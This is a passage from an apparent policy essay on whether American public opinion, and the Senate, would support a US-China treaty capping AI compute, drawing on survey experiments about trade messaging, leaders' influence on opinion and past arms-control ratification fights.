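Respondents know that their answers won't become policy, so they may think less carefully than they would about a real treaty. Survey experiments can still be informative. In 2015, Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto compared some with Swiss referendums in which voters had decided which immigrants would become citizens. The best survey designs came close to reproducing how much each characteristic of an applicant had mattered in the real votes. That result may not extend to limits on AI compute, because few Americans have any idea what 10²⁴ operations means, whereas Swiss voters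 had some idea of what it meant that an applicant spoke German or came from Turkey.

People who don't understand a quantity will probably react weakly to changes in it. Americans barely distinguished between 10 and 1,000 foreign jobs, and jobs are far more familiar than compute. An experiment that varied the compute ratio could therefore find a small effect because respondents didn't understand the ratio, even if many would care about it once a campaign explained it. Respondents would instead rely on what they did understand, such as the word "China" or a statement that the limits were equal.

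Stated support also depends on whether people have to set priorities. *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* (Alfaro, Chen and Chor, 2026) analyses surveys about trade from 2018 to 2022. Between 57 and 62 percent of Americans surveyed supported more limits on imports, but only 23 to 28 percent chose import limits when the same people had to pick three policies out of eight. About two thirds of those surveyed also wanted more free trade agreements. A large majority for a compute cap in a yes-or-no poll could shrink in the same way if people had to choose between the cap and other things they want from their government.

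Online samples are less of a problem for measuring treatment effects than for measuring levels of support. Alexander Coppock, Thomas Leeper and Kevin Mullinix compared 27 pairs of studies in 2018 and found that experiments on convenience samples usually produced effects similar to those on nationally representative samples. This is some reason to trust the fall in support that Yeung and Quek measured, but not the average ratings they reported.

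### When good news about trade backfires

Supporters of a cap may hope to persuade people by explaining how Americans would benefit even if China did too. Alfaro and colleagues tested a similar approach for trade by randomly assigning respondents to read either nothing or one of several short messages based on economic research, each with a graph. The table shows how four of the messages changed respondents' answers, in percentage points.

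| Message | Want more limits on imports | Think trade has been good for most Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports cost manufacturing jobs | +8.1 | −24.8 |
| Chinese imports helped raise total American employment | +1.6 | −2.5 |
| Chinese imports came with lower prices | +5.5 | −5.8 |
| Tariffs raised prices | +3.5 | −16.4 |

Although the last three messages gave people reasons to favour trade, people became more protectionist. The 1.6-point rise could be due to chance, but all three messages had a statistically significant effect on a measure that combined five trade-policy questions. The effects were small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

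Alfaro and colleagues think the messages reminded people of what they already disliked about trade, especially competition for jobs and dealing with China. Respondents who spent little time on the message reacted this way, as did attentive Republicans. But Democrats moved away from protectionism, so the same facts widened the gap between the parties. Removing the word "China" from a message made little difference. If people think of China whenever they read about imports, experiments with an unnamed trading partner may understate how much China matters.

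None of the messages described China's gains, so they did not test how Americans react to learning that both countries benefit. The results do show that a sound argument for cooperation can reduce support for it, and supporters of a compute cap could easily make an argument that has this effect. A paragraph about shared safety, for example, might mostly remind a Republican reader that the agreement is with China.

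Longer explanations may work better. Stefanie Stantcheva showed Americans educational videos about trade, and the one explaining efficiency gains raised support for trade. The subject of the message may matter too. In a 2022 experiment by David Bulman, Americans became more willing to remove tariffs on China after reading that countries that trade more are less likely to fight. Carnegie and Gaikwad's results on peace are similar. The main argument for a cap on AI compute is that it would help avoid a disaster, which is closer to an argument about peace than to one about cheap computers.

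### Does public opinion constrain leaders?

Even with an accurate measure of public support, we could not predict whether the United States would sign a cap on AI compute, because politicians may feel free to ignore opinions that few voters hold strongly. Only 42 percent of Americans follow news about relations with China at least somewhat closely, compared with 70 percent for the economy, according to OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026).

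There is good experimental evidence, though, that politicians pay attention to public opinion. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo surveyed members of Israel's parliament, who were more willing to use military force when they read that the public favoured it. They also expected defying the public to do them heavy political damage. British members of parliament moved towards the public's view of a military presence in the South China Sea after seeing a poll about it. American foreign policy practitioners became more supportive of tougher economic sanctions when they saw that the public wanted them.

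These experiments concern force and sanctions, which voters readily understand. They also isolate public opinion from the other pressures on a government. President Trump retreated from his highest tariffs on China when they were unpopular at home, but China was also retaliating with its own tariffs and restricting exports of critical minerals, so we can't tell how much public opinion contributed.

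### Or do leaders shape opinion?

Republican voters used to be friendlier to free trade, but they now favour import restrictions more than independents do. Alfaro and colleagues attribute this change to Trump's influence on the party. If he could change voters' views on a subject as familiar as trade, a president might have even more influence over opinion about compute, because few voters have a settled view on it.

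Trump has moved towards engagement with China since meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, but many of his own supporters have not followed. Two months after the meeting, Kafura found that 63 percent of Republicans who support Trump's Make America Great Again movement still wanted to limit China's power, while 57 percent of other Republicans preferred cooperation. The movement's supporters make up 61 percent of Republicans, so about 54 percent of the whole party must have wanted to limit China's power, down from 63 percent a year earlier. That is a small drop, though some of it may be due to Republicans following Trump.

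Leaders can also move people in the opposite direction. Democrats' support for cooperation with China rose by 19 points between 2024 and 2025, while Trump was raising tariffs. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs suggests that many Democrats were comfortable with competition under a Democratic president but disliked Trump's version of it. The same cap could therefore gain or lose support depending on who proposed it.

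The trade experiments did not identify any leader who backed the policy, so they may understate support for a compute cap that a hawk proposed and overstate it for one that the respondent's own party opposed. In a 2019 experiment, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that hawkish leaders faced less political backlash than dovish ones for seeking peace with an adversary. A president with a reputation for being tough on China would therefore probably find it easiest to win public support for an AI agreement.

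Officials may care about relative gains too. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer compared how political elites and ordinary people had reacted to 162 experimental treatments. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences, and that many gaps in attitudes reflect who becomes part of the elite rather than what its members know about policy. Experts also split along party lines. Busby, Tama and Monten (2026) surveyed 449 foreign policy leaders for *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role*. Every Democrat in the survey said that tariffs were bad for the American economy, while 53 percent of Republicans said they were good for it. Replacing voters with experts would probably not end the dispute over China's gains.

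### The Senate

Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both. Public opinion in a few dozen states, and among Republican or Democratic primary voters, may matter more than a national majority. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear test explosions by 51 votes to 48, although polls showed that a large majority of Americans supported it.

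Senators have cared about unequal terms before. In 1972 the first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union let the Soviets keep more missile launchers than the United States, which had advantages in bombers and warheads. Congress approved it, but added Senator Henry Jackson's demand that a future treaty not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. In 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that required cuts from rich countries without setting commitments for developing ones, including China.

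A ceiling of 20 units each would satisfy Jackson, because the limits are equal. But senators who reasoned as their predecessors did in 1997 might object that China would not have to cut anything, although it would at least be under a binding limit. A formal treaty on those terms is therefore probably less likely to win Senate approval than the national polls suggest.

A president has other options. Congress approved the 1972 missile agreement by a joint resolution, which needs only a majority in each house. A president can also make some agreements without a vote in Congress. Barack Obama did this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, but Trump withdrew from it three years later. A compute cap made without Congress could begin without much public support, but it would have to survive every presidential election for as long as the danger lasted.
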